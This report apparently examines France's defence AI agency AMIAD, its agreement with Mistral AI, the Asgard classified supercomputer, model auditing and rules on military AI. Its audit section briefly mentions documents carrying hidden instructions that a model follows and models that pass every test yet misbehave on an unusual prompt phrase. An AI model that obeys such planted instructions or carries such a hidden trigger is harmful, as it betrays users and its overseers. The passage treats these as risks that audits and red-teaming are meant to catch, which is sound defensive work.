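| Precision | Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights | Chips with 80 GB | Chips with 432 GB |
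|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 | 1,350 GB | 17 | 4 |
| 8-bit | 1 | 675 GB | 9 | 2 |
| 4-bit | 0.5 | 337.5 GB | 5 | 1 |

A standard Nvidia H100 has 80 GB of memory. The larger figure is for the AMD chips in Alice Recoque, a French civil supercomputer described in insideHPC's *AMD and Eviden to Build €554 France-Based Exascale Supercomputer* (2025).

These are minimum numbers of chips, because the system also needs memory for every conversation in progress. A typical server holds eight chips, which provide 640 GB of memory if they are H100s. The 8-bit version is slightly too large to fit, while the 4-bit version leaves about 300 GB for users' questions and documents. Coarser rounding can make answers slightly worse, so AMIAD should test the compressed version that people will use.

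Mistral Large 3 uses only about 41 billion of its parameters to produce each word. This greatly reduces calculation but doesn't save memory, because the next word may need different parameters.

Much smaller models can run in places without a data centre. A model with 8 billion parameters needs only 4 GB of memory at 4-bit precision, which an ordinary laptop can provide. A ship at sea cannot count on a permanent link to a computer near Paris. The March 2025 protocol with Mistral AI covers research on models that run on onboard equipment, according to the Ministère des Armées. In January 2025, Rondepierre told deputies that energy is not always plentiful on operations and that AMIAD wanted to do as much as possible with as little as possible, according to the Assemblée nationale record.

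### Asgard

Asgard is the ministry's main machine for training AI on classified data. Its name is short for *Architecture souveraine de génération d'intelligence artificielle pour la recherche et la défense*. The Ministère des Armées (2024) announced on 24 October 2024 that it had awarded the contract for the machine to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American computer maker, and Orange, the French telecoms company. They were to install it at Mont-Valérien, a military site in Suresnes, just west of Paris.

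The ministry expected delivery in autumn 2025 and full operation by the end of the year. It inaugurated the machine in September 2025, according to AASSDN's *AMIAD, une agence clé pour l'IA de défense* (2026). Theatrum Belli's *Guerre des drones*, an article on a report by French senators, gives the same month for its entry into service. The public sources do not show when it reached full capacity.

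Asgard can handle data up to the level *secret spécial France*, according to the ministry's press kit of early 2025. *Spécial France* restricts information to French nationals, so even an allied officer with equivalent clearance may not see it. The machine has no internet connection, and only French citizens with security clearance may maintain it. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard* adds that its designers divided the machine into compartments and made its activity traceable for audits.

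No official figure for Asgard's capacity appears to be public. The ministry calls it the most powerful classified supercomputer for AI in Europe, but few countries disclose such machines, so the comparison is hard to check. One passage of the press kit leaves out the word "classified", which makes the claim much bigger. For comparison, the latest extension of the French civil supercomputer Jean Zay has 1,456 Nvidia H100 chips, according to GENCI's *2025 année charnière*. If Mensch was counting military machines when he said that Mistral AI had the largest computing cluster in France, the company has more computing power than Asgard.

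Rondepierre's remark that retraining a large language model would occupy the whole computer dates from January 2025, so it concerned the machine AMIAD had before Asgard. A rough calculation shows why he would say this. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each fragment of text. A model with 41 billion active parameters, trained on 10 trillion fragments (an invented but realistic amount), would therefore need about 2.5 million billion billion operations. A machine with 1,456 H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed would take about seven weeks, during which it could do nothing else, and the engineers would have to start again if the result was disappointing.

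Adapting an existing model is a more realistic use for Asgard. The ministry said in 2024 it was buying computing capacity to train and specialise models. AMIAD also has to share the machine, which is meant to serve defence companies as well as the forces.

The picture of Asgard in Army Recognition's article on the Mistral AI agreement is not evidence that the company's models run there. Asgard is better suited to work on intelligence reports or recordings from military sensors than to everyday office use, because most of the ministry's staff do not work on a secret network. For a Mistral AI assistant for all staff, like the GenIAl.intradef chatbot that AMIAD helped to build, the ordinary internal network or the unclassified cloud that the digital commissariat is building would make more sense.

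### What "sovereign" covers

French officials call Asgard sovereign, and several protections support that description. The machine is on French soil, French citizens maintain it, and no foreign company can read its data or switch it off over the internet. A French model whose weights are stored on the machine would also keep working if its supplier closed down.

HPE is an American company, and Asgard very probably contains chips from another, Nvidia. The ministry has not published a parts list, but about three months after the machine was ordered, Rondepierre told deputies that Nvidia had a near-monopoly on graphics processors and that the ministry was obliged to buy them through its partners.

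An American export ban would not stop the chips already in Suresnes from working, but it would make replacing broken parts or buying a successor harder. Rondepierre expected the machine to be obsolete within a few years. France therefore has more control over Asgard's daily use than over getting new equipment for it. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Palantir, cloud et IA militaire, les nouvelles dépendances de la défense française* (2026) treats technological dependence on the United States as a central question for the French forces' freedom of action.

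Alice Recoque shows that a French public machine can do without Nvidia's graphics processors, but its chips come from AMD, which is also American. Changing manufacturers can also mean rewriting and retesting software, and Rondepierre pointed out that software and chips depend closely on each other. He said that if a French or European company offered an alternative, the ministry would have to consider how it could use it.

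In 2024 the ministry also announced a longer-term industrial plan for AI supercomputers. The DGA leads it, and participants include AMIAD, CEA's military division and the foreign intelligence service. Possible measures include research on new computer designs and a university chair, so the plan will not produce a French competitor to Nvidia soon.

The Ministère des Armées has since described its aim more modestly. In *La France désigne l'intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026), it wrote that it must be sovereign in designing and operating its systems and "control the dependencies to which it consents". This fits Asgard, where the ministry has accepted American hardware in exchange for keeping its data and models under French control.

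### Fine-tuning or searching documents

To fine-tune a model on defence data, as Mistral AI has promised to do, engineers might start with several thousand maintenance notes, each paired with a good summary. The software measures the probability the model assigned to each word of the good summary, then changes the model's weights slightly to raise that probability. After many rounds, the model writes better summaries, even of notes that were not in its training data.

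Changing all the weights takes much more memory than running the model. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer stores the proposed changes and other intermediate values as well as the weights. Mistral Large 3 would need 10,800 GB, which would take at least 135 H100 chips.

Engineers often avoid this by leaving the original weights alone and training a small add-on, called an adapter. A table of weights with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million numbers. An adapter can represent the change to it as the product of two narrow tables, one of 8,192 by 16 and the other of 16 by 8,192, which together hold 262,144 numbers, or about 0.4% of the original. This makes fine-tuning affordable for a small agency, although a model usually cannot learn as much through an adapter as through full retraining.

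Alternatively, a separate program can search documents for the passages that best match a question and give them to the model, as on CEA's platform.

The better method depends on the problem. If a mechanic needs to know how tightly to fasten a bolt, the model should look it up in the current manual. The answer can then cite the page, and staff only have to replace the file when the manual changes. A fine-tuned model might give an old figure with no hint that it could be wrong. But if the model keeps misinterpreting naval abbreviations, retrieving more pages that contain them will not help much, and fine-tuning might.

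Military language is a known weakness of language models. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a NATO exploratory team stressed that chatbots need accurate knowledge of military jargon. The paper also warns that commercial models may invent facts or show political bias, and fine-tuning does not reliably fix either problem.

Other countries have already adapted open models for defence. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes Defense Llama, which the American company Scale AI built on Meta's Llama, using material that included US military guidelines on armed conflict. Defense Llama answers in the style of the American intelligence community. ChatBIT, a Chinese model for military communication and analysing public information, also started from Llama. Neither project needed a new model, which supports AMIAD's choice to start with an existing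 one.

### When the model itself becomes secret

A model can memorise parts of its training text and repeat them when prompted in certain ways. An attacker may also be able to work out whether a particular document was in the training data. Engineers can reduce these risks, but they can't easily confirm by inspecting the weights that no secrets remain.

The cautious rule is therefore to give a fine-tuned model the same classification as the most secret document used to train it. If AMIAD fine-tuned a model on 9,000 unclassified maintenance reports and 50 secret ones, the whole model would become secret, and most of the technicians who wrote the unclassified reports could not use it. AMIAD might do better to leave out the 50 secret reports.

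Mistral AI therefore could not take such a model back to its own offices or use it to improve its civilian products. Rondepierre mentioned that the company employed foreigners as well as French people, and the foreign engineers could not work on data marked *spécial France*. Mistral AI can send only people the ministry is allowed to admit, and they may not be its best specialists for the job.

Search makes it easier to keep secrets apart, because the program can check each user's access rights before it retrieves a document. Two officers could ask the same model the same question and get answers based on different files. This works only if the files have correct labels and the program applies them properly. The program also cannot let someone on an unclassified network search a secret archive.

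The ministry's separate data stores are a further obstacle. Keeping them separate makes each one safer, but an AI system may need data from several to be useful. For example, to predict which vehicles will break down on an operation, it might need their repair records, which may be unclassified, and their planned routes, which may be secret.

Rondepierre said combining such data conflicted with security principles and the design of the ministry's information systems. He expected that even technical solutions would leave questions about working habits, risk and perhaps regulation. The ministry has not announced a general solution. Separate adapters might help, since AMIAD could keep one shared model and load a secret adapter only on the secret network. An adapter trained on secret data would still need the same protection as that data.

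### What AMIAD checks

Rondepierre told the deputies that AMIAD "naturally" audits outside tools for security and alignment, so that it knows precisely what they contain. Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its users and makers intend. He did not describe the audits, name any tool that had failed one, or mention Mistral AI's models specifically.

A security audit would look for weaknesses in the software and ways to extract confidential data. It should also cover attacks through documents, because a file can contain hidden instructions that the model follows. Theatrum Belli's *Repenser la cybersécurité à l'ère de l'IA de défense* treats the model and its training data as security concerns separate from the computers around them. An alignment audit would test whether the model follows instructions, refuses what it should and flags questions it cannot answer.

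Because AMIAD has the weights, its engineers can run as many tests as they like without the supplier watching, and can examine the model's internal calculations. But Rondepierre's hope of knowing exactly what is inside a language model is too ambitious. The weights are hundreds of billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program, and they do not include a list of the texts the model was trained on. A model could behave well in every test and still behave badly when a prompt contains an unusual phrase.

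He made a similar claim in the same hearing, that the engineers who produce a system know its effects very exactly and can explain them. This is reasonable for a program that calculates where to aim a gun, because engineers can test it on thousands of recorded drone flights. It is much less convincing for a chatbot, because users can ask it anything.

Under the 2024 instruction, AMIAD's quality, certification and data cell is responsible for most of the organised checking. The cell sets the method for evaluating outside products and assesses whether the agency's own products meet requirements. AMIAD's AI experts can examine what other developers have built. If AMIAD builds a search tool around a Mistral AI model, it has to check both the company's work and its own.

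This cell is part of the project management sub-directorate, whose head is also responsible for getting products into service on time. A manager who is late with a product may be tempted to accept a weak test result. Working closely with a project can help testers find faults early, but it does not make them independent.

The instruction does not specify how AMIAD's labels differ from its certificates or what a product must do to get either. AMIAD has not published a list of approved products. It would also need a rule for updates, because a certificate for one version of a model is only weak evidence that the next version meets the same requirements.

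A Mistral AI tool may need several kinds of approval.

| Decision | What has to be decided | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Security accreditation | Whether the system may handle data of a given sensitivity | An official whom the ministry has not named |
| Technical evaluation | Whether the model works well and behaves as intended | AMIAD's experts |
| Label or certificate | Whether the product meets AMIAD's standards | AMIAD |
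| Acceptance of a delivery | Whether Mistral AI supplied what the ministry ordered | The ministry, as buyer |

One approval does not imply another. A search tool could protect secret documents perfectly and still give the wrong answer a quarter of the time. Weapons need a separate legal review that a general-purpose office assistant does not need.

### Few public tests

No AMIAD test methods or results from 2025 or 2026 appear to be public, for Mistral AI's models or anyone else's. The early 2025 press kit lists policies on evaluating performance, security and reliability among the agency's aims, but contains no such policies.

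The closest public evidence of how AMIAD checks models is a competition on protecting AI systems. AMIAD experts sat on the jury with specialists from the cyber defence command, the DGA and the ministry's innovation agency. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Sécurisation de l'intelligence artificielle*, one of the two winners was the French company PRISM Eval, whose tool, BET, looks for prompts that make a language model misbehave. The ministry mentioned Le Chat, Mistral AI's assistant, as an example of the chatbots that use such models. AMIAD therefore knows of at least one suitable tool, but the prize does not show that AMIAD uses BET on the models it buys.

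Researchers elsewhere have published tests of language models for military use. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested how well 21 commercial and open models follow principles from American military doctrine, and found large differences between them and systematic failures. It concluded that models need tests designed for military use before anyone deploys them in critical work. *SALUTE* (2026), a Korean project funded mostly by the arms company Hanwha Systems, covers both testing and adapting language models for defence.

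AMIAD could not adopt the American test unchanged, because French forces follow their own rules and mostly work in French. It also has good reasons to keep some material secret. Published questions could end up in a model's training data, which would inflate its score, and a list of failures would help an attacker. AMIAD could still publish its method and overall scores without the questions, which would let outsiders judge whether the tests were serious.

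Even the number of test questions alone would help show how precise a score is. The imaginary search tool found the right naval manual for 85% of 200 test questions. If those questions are a random sample of real ones, the usual margin of error is about five percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 80% to 90%. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 1,200 questions. A report that gave only the 85% would leave out this uncertainty, which matters when the ministry compares two versions that score a few points apart.

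The planned international centre in Rennes, which the ministry announced on 12 November 2026, may eventually produce public evaluation methods. According to Le Monde Informatique, these common methods are meant to let allies trust one another's systems. The centre is planned to have at least 34 staff, half of them French. Six allied countries had shown interest by mid-November, but none had formally committed, and a meeting in March 2027 is meant to decide who takes part. The centre is due to open in summer 2027, about a year and a half before the Mistral AI agreement may expire.

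## What has the agreement been used for so far?

Neither the ministry nor Mistral AI appears to have publicly named any project that the ministry ordered under the agreement. The press and the ministry have linked Mistral AI or AMIAD to several projects, but some began before the agreement, and the command system Arcadia will mostly need separate contracts.

| Project | Stage | Mistral AI's part | Link to the agreement |
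|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting arms contracts | Unknown | Reported in October 2026 | Possible |
| Planning naval missions | Unknown | Reported in October 2026 | Possible |
| Pendragon, a robotic combat unit | Experiment planned for 2027 | Reported in October 2026, but vaguely | Possible for software only |
| Joint research | Under way | Confirmed by both sides | Weak, because it started under the March 2025 protocol |
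| GenIAl.intradef, the ministry's chatbot | In use since December 2024 | Unknown | The chatbot is a year older |
| Arcadia | Tested in June 2026 | Reported by several outlets | Possible for Mistral AI's share only |

### Arms contracts and naval missions

The most specific list of uses appears in the social media summary of Thierry's interview with Alain Droniou, AMIAD's technical sub-director, for the French technology site Numerama. It lists writing arms contracts, planning naval missions and running the Pendragon unit as purposes of the partnership with Mistral AI. Droniou is well placed to know how AMIAD uses the company's models, but the summary is an editor's and doesn't specify whether staff use these tools daily, are testing them or are still waiting for them.

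Contract drafting is a plausible use. The DGA already has a large collection of model clauses, and a language model can pick out the relevant ones, adapt them to a purchase and find contradictions. A lawyer still has to read the result, because using "may" where a clause needs "must" can be expensive.

The DGA was also preparing to use AI in its purchasing work when the agreement began. On 20 January 2026, twelve days after the ministry's announcement, it held its first working group on AI with the trade unions. According to one union's minutes, CGT's *DGA* (2026), the group covers AI in areas such as purchasing and human resources, but not AI inside weapons programmes. The DGA was also setting up a data and AI centre in its digital systems department. The timing is consistent with a link to the agreement, but the minutes mention neither Mistral AI nor AMIAD, and the union's purchasing example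 is about processing suppliers' bids.

The model's role in naval planning is less clear, because ordinary planning software is better at calculating routes and fuel reserves. A model could read orders, port rules and weather bulletins, pass the relevant figures to that software and write up the result. The naval tool may work this way, since Numerama filed the interview under AI agents, among other topics, and an agent is a model that carries out a series of steps using other programs. It is not known which ships or headquarters have the tool, if any do yet.

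### Pendragon

Pendragon is a project to test France's first robotic combat unit by 2027, with aerial drones and ground robots working together. The Senate report *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l’usage de l’intelligence artificielle* (Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc, 2026) called it a necessary step but too small for the change the French forces need.

Mistral AI's role in the project is unclear, partly because Numerama uses the French verb *piloter*, which can mean steering a machine or managing a project. A language model could help with either. It could turn an order such as "watch the bridge and report any vehicle" into separate tasks for each robot, or help the unit's officers prepare an exercise. It would not keep a drone steady in the wind, because that takes fast, specialised control software.

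Numerama's description of the same interview lists Arcadia, the Mistral AI partnership and Pendragon as if they were separate projects, so there is little evidence connecting Mistral AI to the robots.

Mistral AI's models will have to be small if they run on the robots. Le Gleut and colleagues point out that computing power, energy and heat limit the AI that a drone or vehicle can carry. A larger model could run at a headquarters, but an enemy could cut the robots off from it by jamming the radio link.

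It is also not known who pays for Mistral AI's work on Pendragon. The company does not make drones or ground robots, so the ministry must be buying those under other contracts. AMIAD could order software and engineers' time under the agreement, or the two sides could treat the work as research under the March 2025 protocol, which covers robotics.

### Joint research

The research partnership is well confirmed but has no known results. Mistral AI's page of 24 April 2026 still listed almost the same research subjects, and the same plan to industrialise products, that the ministère des Armées had announced thirteen months earlier.

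The company's page names no model, prototype or fielded product, so it is evidence of little more than a continuing relationship. The repetition does not mean that the work has stalled, because research on robots can easily take more than a year and the ministry may want to keep the results secret.

Scientific papers would be the easiest results for outsiders to check. Rondepierre told deputies in January 2025 that AMIAD's team at Palaiseau concentrated on fundamental research and publishing papers, according to the Assemblée nationale record. A joint paper from AMIAD and Mistral AI would show what they had tried and how well it worked. Finished products are harder to trace because the forces could use one for years without announcing who built the model inside it.

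### The ministry's chatbot

GenIAl.intradef is the ministry's best-documented language-model tool. It takes its name from Intradef, the ministry's internal network. According to Ministère des Armées' *GenIAl.intradef* (2025), an entry in a civil service library of reform projects, development began in 2022 and staff gradually gained access from December 2024. This is almost certainly the chatbot that AMIAD delivered in 2024, although other parts of the ministry did much of the work:

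- the data and AI centre of the secretariat-general for administration built the platform;
- the defence staff sponsored it;
- AMIAD produced a language model that knows the ministry's vocabulary;
- the ministry's digital and network services helped put it into operation.

Staff can use it to ask questions, draft texts, and summarise or translate documents. The Ministère des Armées press release of February 2025 also lists transcribing recordings and extracting text from images.

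AMIAD very probably adapted an existing model, given how little computing power it had at the time. The ministry has not said which one. One of Mistral AI's open models would have been a natural choice, but so would several others.

The chatbot runs on computing capacity that the ministry installed on Intradef. It also benefits from Artemis.IA, an older project that provides a secure base for AI services. At the January 2025 hearing, the deputy Édouard Bénard complained that the project, which the ministry had given to Thales and the IT company Atos, had shown no concrete results. Rondepierre replied that he had designed it in 2015, probably too early for the technology, but that some things had still come of it. He also praised the effort that had gone into the chatbot.

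The agreement could have improved GenIAl.intradef without most users noticing, because AMIAD could order a newer Mistral AI model and put it behind the same chat page. Before the agreement, the ministry already planned to connect the chatbot to other software and perhaps offer specialised assistants, possibly including one for contract drafting. No announcement appears to show that the agreement contributed to any of these changes.

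Ruitenberg (2026), in *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*, reported that the army had also developed its own language model for staff officers, Berthier, named after Napoleon's chief of staff. The army may have adapted an existing model rather than trained one from scratch. If it adapted a Mistral AI model, it could have used an open one without placing an order under the agreement.

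AMIAD also had working products before the agreement, with no known connection to Mistral AI. Rondepierre told the deputies that the agency had supplied operational tools against disinformation since 2024 and could detect deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos and recordings). A new AI tool in the French forces may therefore not result from the agreement, even if AMIAD supplied it.

### Arcadia

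Arcadia, the French general staff's future command software, is one of a group of systems that connect sensors, weapons and headquarters, so that information from a drone, for example, quickly reaches a commander and a unit that can act on it. AI sorts the information and suggests courses of action. The senators compare Arcadia with Ukraine's Delta and with Maven, from the American company Palantir. Euronews' *Manœuvres de l’OTAN : la France teste une IA de combat* (2026) presents Arcadia as Europe's answer to Maven, which NATO uses.

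France tested Arcadia at a NATO exercise in Poland in June 2026. Lausson (2026), in *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »*, reported after a press presentation on 29 September that the system will not enter service before the end of 2027. The Middle East Observer's *Europe Tests AI Alternative to Palantir's Battlefield System* (2026), which credits Arcadia to a consortium that includes Mistral AI, Safran, Thales and Airbus, was therefore premature in describing the exercise as the start of deployment.

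There is better evidence for Mistral AI's role in Arcadia than for its role in Pendragon, because several outlets name the company in connection with Arcadia. Its contribution is less clear. A language model would be most useful for summarising field reports and letting officers ask questions about them in ordinary French. Other software would have to combine radar tracks and positions on a map.

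Most of the money for Arcadia will have to come from outside the agreement. According to La Lettre's *Thales : Patrice Caine joue son va-tout* (2026), the programme will cost billions of euros, and the armed forces want to open it to competition. Thales expects to face Systematic, a Danish software company, and ChapsVision, a French data specialist. La Lettre's *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions* (2026) adds that Thales built a rival to Maven in five months and plans to bid for every layer of Arcadia.

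The ministry cannot use a contract with Mistral AI to choose between Thales and Systematic. Taking part in the June trial does not seem to guarantee a place in the final system, since Thales still has to compete for one. The same may be true of Mistral AI.

The ministry could still use the agreement to pay for Mistral AI's share of Arcadia, with AMIAD ordering models and handing them to whichever company assembles the system. The ministry could also sign a separate contract with Mistral AI, or the winning company could hire it as a subcontractor. AMIAD would manage the orders only if the ministry used the agreement. Under a subcontract, Mistral AI would answer to Thales or one of its rivals, and AMIAD might have little say. It is not known which route the ministry used for the June trial or has chosen for the finished system.

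Even if the ministry does use the agreement, it will have little time to do so. If the agreement expires in December 2028, Arcadia will have been in service for about a year at most by then.

France also hoped for European funding but did not get it. La Lettre contrasted Arcadia, which seemed too French, with shortlisted bidders that included around ten manufacturers from several countries. The Germans had already had doubts. In September, *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem* (Stanciuc, 2026) described internal notes, seen by Politico, in which the German government worried about replacing dependence on the United States with dependence on France. That worry is much the same as the objection that Arcadia was too French, but it does not prove that Germany blocked the funding.

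The refusal has no direct effect on the agreement, which France funds on its own. But it makes Arcadia more expensive for France, or more dependent on finding partners. Mistral AI's French origin, which helped it win over the ministry, could be a disadvantage in a European programme.

### How to tell whether it works

User numbers are the simplest measure of use, and another defence ministry has published them. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, had more than a million unique users almost two months after its launch, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. Some of them may have opened the tool only once, so the number of weekly users would be more informative. But the American figure shows that a ministry can publish a total without revealing what its staff ask.

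The French ministry does not appear to have published a comparable figure for GenIAl.intradef or for anything under the agreement. It has said the chatbot is for all its staff, which sets an upper limit of about 260,000 users but does not show how many people use it.

Time saved would be a better measure, and it is close to what the ministry says it wants. Olivier Aguillon, who heads an AI unit at the defence staff, said in the Ministère des Armées press release that officers should spend the time they save on staff work that needs more thought. But the saving is easy to overestimate because someone has to check what the model writes.

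The ministry would have to measure time and errors together, as an invented example shows. Suppose a buyer needs 60 minutes to draft a set of clauses by hand. With a language model, drafting takes 15 minutes and checking takes another 25, so the buyer saves 20 minutes. If one draft in twenty contains a mistake that the buyer misses and that later takes four hours to fix, that adds an average of 12 minutes per draft and reduces the saving to 8 minutes. A survey of drafting times alone would show a saving of 45 minutes.

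The CGT asked for something similar at the DGA working group. It wanted the DGA to establish a real need, define the expected gains and justify its choice of tool before adopting it. The staff who do the work would then confirm whether the tool had improved the handling of bids in purchasing, or made reading CVs more efficient in recruitment. The union also asked for a review of where the DGA already used AI and what it had gained. No such review appears to be public. The union has an interest in protecting jobs and working conditions, but its method is sound, and purchasing staff would notice errors that a satisfaction survey misses.

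Arcadia and Pendragon need other measures. For a command system, these could include how long a report takes to reach the right officer, how often the software misses something important, and whether it still works when communications fail. The ministry has good reason to keep some of the results secret.

In January 2025, Rondepierre suggested a broader test, telling deputies that AMIAD would have accomplished a good part of its mission if its 300 experts could deliver in 2026 what private companies managed to deliver. That is ambitious, but he did not say which products he would compare or how. Passing the test would also be weak evidence about the agreement, because a product's success could depend more on AMIAD's engineers than on Mistral AI's models.

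The ministry could separate the two by comparing staff who have a new Mistral AI tool with similar staff still using the old one. This would not need a special experiment, since the ministry tends to introduce such tools gradually. GenIAl.intradef reached different parts of the ministry over several months, and a comparison during that time would have shown how much it helped. The ministry has not published such a comparison, but it could make one for the next tool it orders from Mistral AI if it measures staff's work before the tool arrives.

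## Who sets the limits on military use, and who checks AMIAD?

International law, French law and the minister set the limits on military use, and a defence ethics committee advises on them. AMIAD "does not draw up AI ethics for the ministry", Rondepierre told deputies in January 2025, according to the Assemblée nationale record. Mistral AI adds few limits of its own, because its published ban on military uses does not cover software on a customer's own machines. Parliament and the Court of Auditors can check AMIAD from outside the ministry, but secrecy restricts what they can see or publish.

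### The ethics committee

The Comité d'éthique de la défense dates from 2020. Its chair from the start has been Bernard Pêcheur, a former section president at the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The minister asks the committee for opinions but can disregard them.

The committee's opinion on AI, *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* (2025), contains nine principles and twelve recommendations. According to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, it dates from 12 February 2025, ten months before the ministry notified the agreement with Mistral AI, so the committee could not assess that agreement. The opinion does cover most of what the ministry might do with the models, from drafting staff notes to targeting.

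According to the committee, military AI is subject to the same law as everything else the forces use. In an armed conflict, that means international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and restricts weapons, and the French constitution, laws and decrees. The criminal code also punishes war crimes. The minister's AI strategy of January 2024, an instruction to the whole ministry, ranks below these. The committee's recommendations have no legal force of their own.

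One of the committee's principles is hard to apply to language models. The committee wants every AI system to be tested and validated for defined uses, and checked again when the system or its uses change. AMIAD could do this for a tool that searches repair manuals. But an officer could use a general chatbot to summarise a logistics report and then ask it which bridge to attack, without anyone approving the second use. Separate assistants for separate tasks would make the principle easier to follow.

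The committee also wants the ministry to define the responsibilities of everyone involved, including manufacturers, programmers and the people who label training data. That would include Mistral AI's engineers if they fine-tuned a model for operations. Soldiers should learn to notice when an AI function is failing and keep the skills to fight without it.

The committee does not oppose military AI. It rejects advance bans on research topics, partly because the forces need to understand weapons an enemy might use. It gets some of its information from AMIAD. Its members visited the agency in 2024, and the opinion uses as examples six systems that AMIAD showed at that year's Eurosatory arms fair.

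AMIAD itself has some influence on the rules. Under the 2024 Ministère des Armées instruction, its legal and ethics cell leads the ministry's discussions of AI law and ethics, together with the legal directorate. Rondepierre said other ministries also consult the agency on international regulation, though it does not take part in the negotiations.

### Autonomous weapons and legal review

The committee set out the French position on autonomous weapons in an April 2021 opinion. According to the summary in EGE's *Cadre juridique éthique et normatif*, France rejects lethal weapons that can select and attack a target without sufficient human involvement, but accepts weapons with some autonomy under strict conditions, provided that humans keep effective control. CMF's *Le chef militaire et l'automatisation du combat* quotes the committee's definition of the weapons France accepts, in which commanders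 agree to delegate a certain number of calculations to the system.

Much depends on what "sufficient" and "effective" mean. Many likely uses fall between a drone that fires only after an officer approves the target, which is clearly acceptable, and one that hunts for people in a city on its own, which is clearly not.

France also has to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. When France studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The review can take place while the ministry is preparing a weapon, while it is building it, and again once the forces are using it. A change to the weapon or to how the forces use it requires a new review if the change could invalidate the earlier opinion.

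The ethics committee points out that AI is not in itself a weapon, so a tool that drafts arms contracts does not need this review. But some military uses of AI can be unlawful, for example if nobody can limit their effects. The committee wants a review from beginning to end when AI identifies or classifies targets or opens fire.

If a Mistral AI model gave tasks to armed robots in a unit like Pendragon, the review should therefore include the model. If AMIAD installed a newer version six months after the lawyers approved the system, their opinion could still apply as long as the new version only wrote tidier reports. The system would need another review if the new version interpreted "fire only if attacked" differently, and AMIAD would have to run tests to find out whether it did.

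Rondepierre said AI changed the kind of evidence the ministry had to provide for an Article 36 review, but he did not think it called the review itself into question. Engineers can calculate how far a shell will fly, but for a model that has learned from data they mostly have test results, which provide little evidence about untested situations. It is not publicly known whether any system containing a Mistral AI model has gone through such a review.

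### Why the EU AI Act does not apply

The EU adopted the AI Act, its general regulation on AI, in June 2024. The Act excludes AI systems sold or used for military, defence or national security purposes, including civilian products that the forces use for defence, with or without changes. According to the ethics committee, the exclusion exists because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and because public international law takes precedence.

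At the January 2025 hearing, the deputy Catherine Rimbert said the EU prohibited AI drones that could find and target people, and asked how France could catch up under such limits. Rondepierre replied, subject to checking, that defence was exempt from EU law and that weapons were a matter for each state, which is correct as far as the AI Act is concerned.

Because the exclusion depends on purpose, it may not cover everything the ministry and the affiliated bodies do. A CEA team using a Mistral AI model for solar panel research would struggle to claim that the work was for defence. A ministry tool that sorts applications for civilian jobs is harder to classify. The committee, by contrast, worried that civilian rules might first apply to AI for personnel, finance and logistics, and later delay operations that need the same data.

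The Act also affects the forces indirectly, because Mistral AI's civilian products must comply with it. The committee noted that the regulation is 257 pages long and feared it could make European research and industry fall behind, leaving the French forces with only "other people's AI".

Rondepierre said he personally doubted that AI needed more regulation. He expected any new rules to cover how AI is used rather than the technology itself, which would be difficult to control now that anyone can run powerful algorithms on an ordinary computer.

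### When a drone loses its radio link

Rondepierre's main ethical argument was that commanders remain responsible for what AI systems do, so AMIAD must give them the means to exercise that responsibility. He called this an absolute imperative, though not one that came from regulation, and said he would have failed in his mission if commanders lacked those means.

He described two ways to keep an armed drone under command. In the first, a commander approves each shot, but this requires a radio link, and he noted that jamming is almost constant in Ukraine. In the second, the commander gives the drone a clear order before launch about when it may fire, and the drone follows it after losing the link.

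The second method is defensible, because an artillery crew cannot call back a shell either, and nobody concludes that the shell is outside human control. But a drone can stay in the air much longer than a shell and choose among targets the commander has never seen.

One hypothetical order allows a drone to attack tanks in a two-kilometre square of open country for 20 minutes, after a check that no civilians are there. Another allows it to attack any military-looking vehicle in a town for six hours. Both set conditions in advance, as Rondepierre described, but the commander has a good idea of what the drone will hit only under the first. The limits on area, time and type of target therefore matter as much as the fact that a human gave the order. Rondepierre gave no such limits at the hearing, though classified rules may contain them.

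The committee also wants commanders to report their decisions to a higher authority. This is difficult if the drone is jammed and explodes on its target, because its records may be lost with it. The officer who sent it could be responsible for a strike without finding out why the drone selected that vehicle.

The chair of the hearing, Jean-Michel Jacques, warned Rondepierre that many people would cite their personal criminal liability as a reason not to follow AMIAD's bold approach. He thought this was often a false excuse for doing nothing. It may sometimes be one, but an officer who will have to answer for a machine's mistakes has good reason to ask how AMIAD tested the machine.

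### Human review as a formality

At the same hearing, the deputy Catherine Hervieu raised the opposite case, in which a human is present but hardly checks the AI's suggestions. She said Israeli army operators reportedly looked only very briefly at the targets AI suggested before ordering strikes, and asked what AMIAD had learned from this.

Rondepierre would not comment on international events, but he accepted part of the concern. One aim of military AI is to shorten the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and he said humans could no longer keep up if that cycle became almost instantaneous. He did not think this was inevitable, because people decide how to design and use the tools. He said AMIAD worked with the forces so that they could always make meaningful decisions.

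This is true but sets no standard. If software suggests 240 targets a day and one officer checks them in an eight-hour shift, each target gets two minutes. Giving each one 15 minutes would take 60 hours, so the headquarters would need eight officers. A headquarters that bought the software to save staff might not want to assign that many to check its suggestions.

Even with enough time, people tend to trust a system that is usually right. The ministry could measure this by adding known false targets to exercises and counting how many the officers reject. The committee recommends studies of how people use AI under real operating conditions, which could include such a test.

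Some suggestions are also easier to check than others. DeMAIA, which AMIAD showed in 2024, draws a red rectangle around people or vehicles on the screens inside a Griffon armoured vehicle. The crew can look at the picture and see whether the software is right. If a language model summarises 40 intelligence reports and recommends a target, the officer has to read the reports to check it, but may think that unnecessary if the summary is well written.

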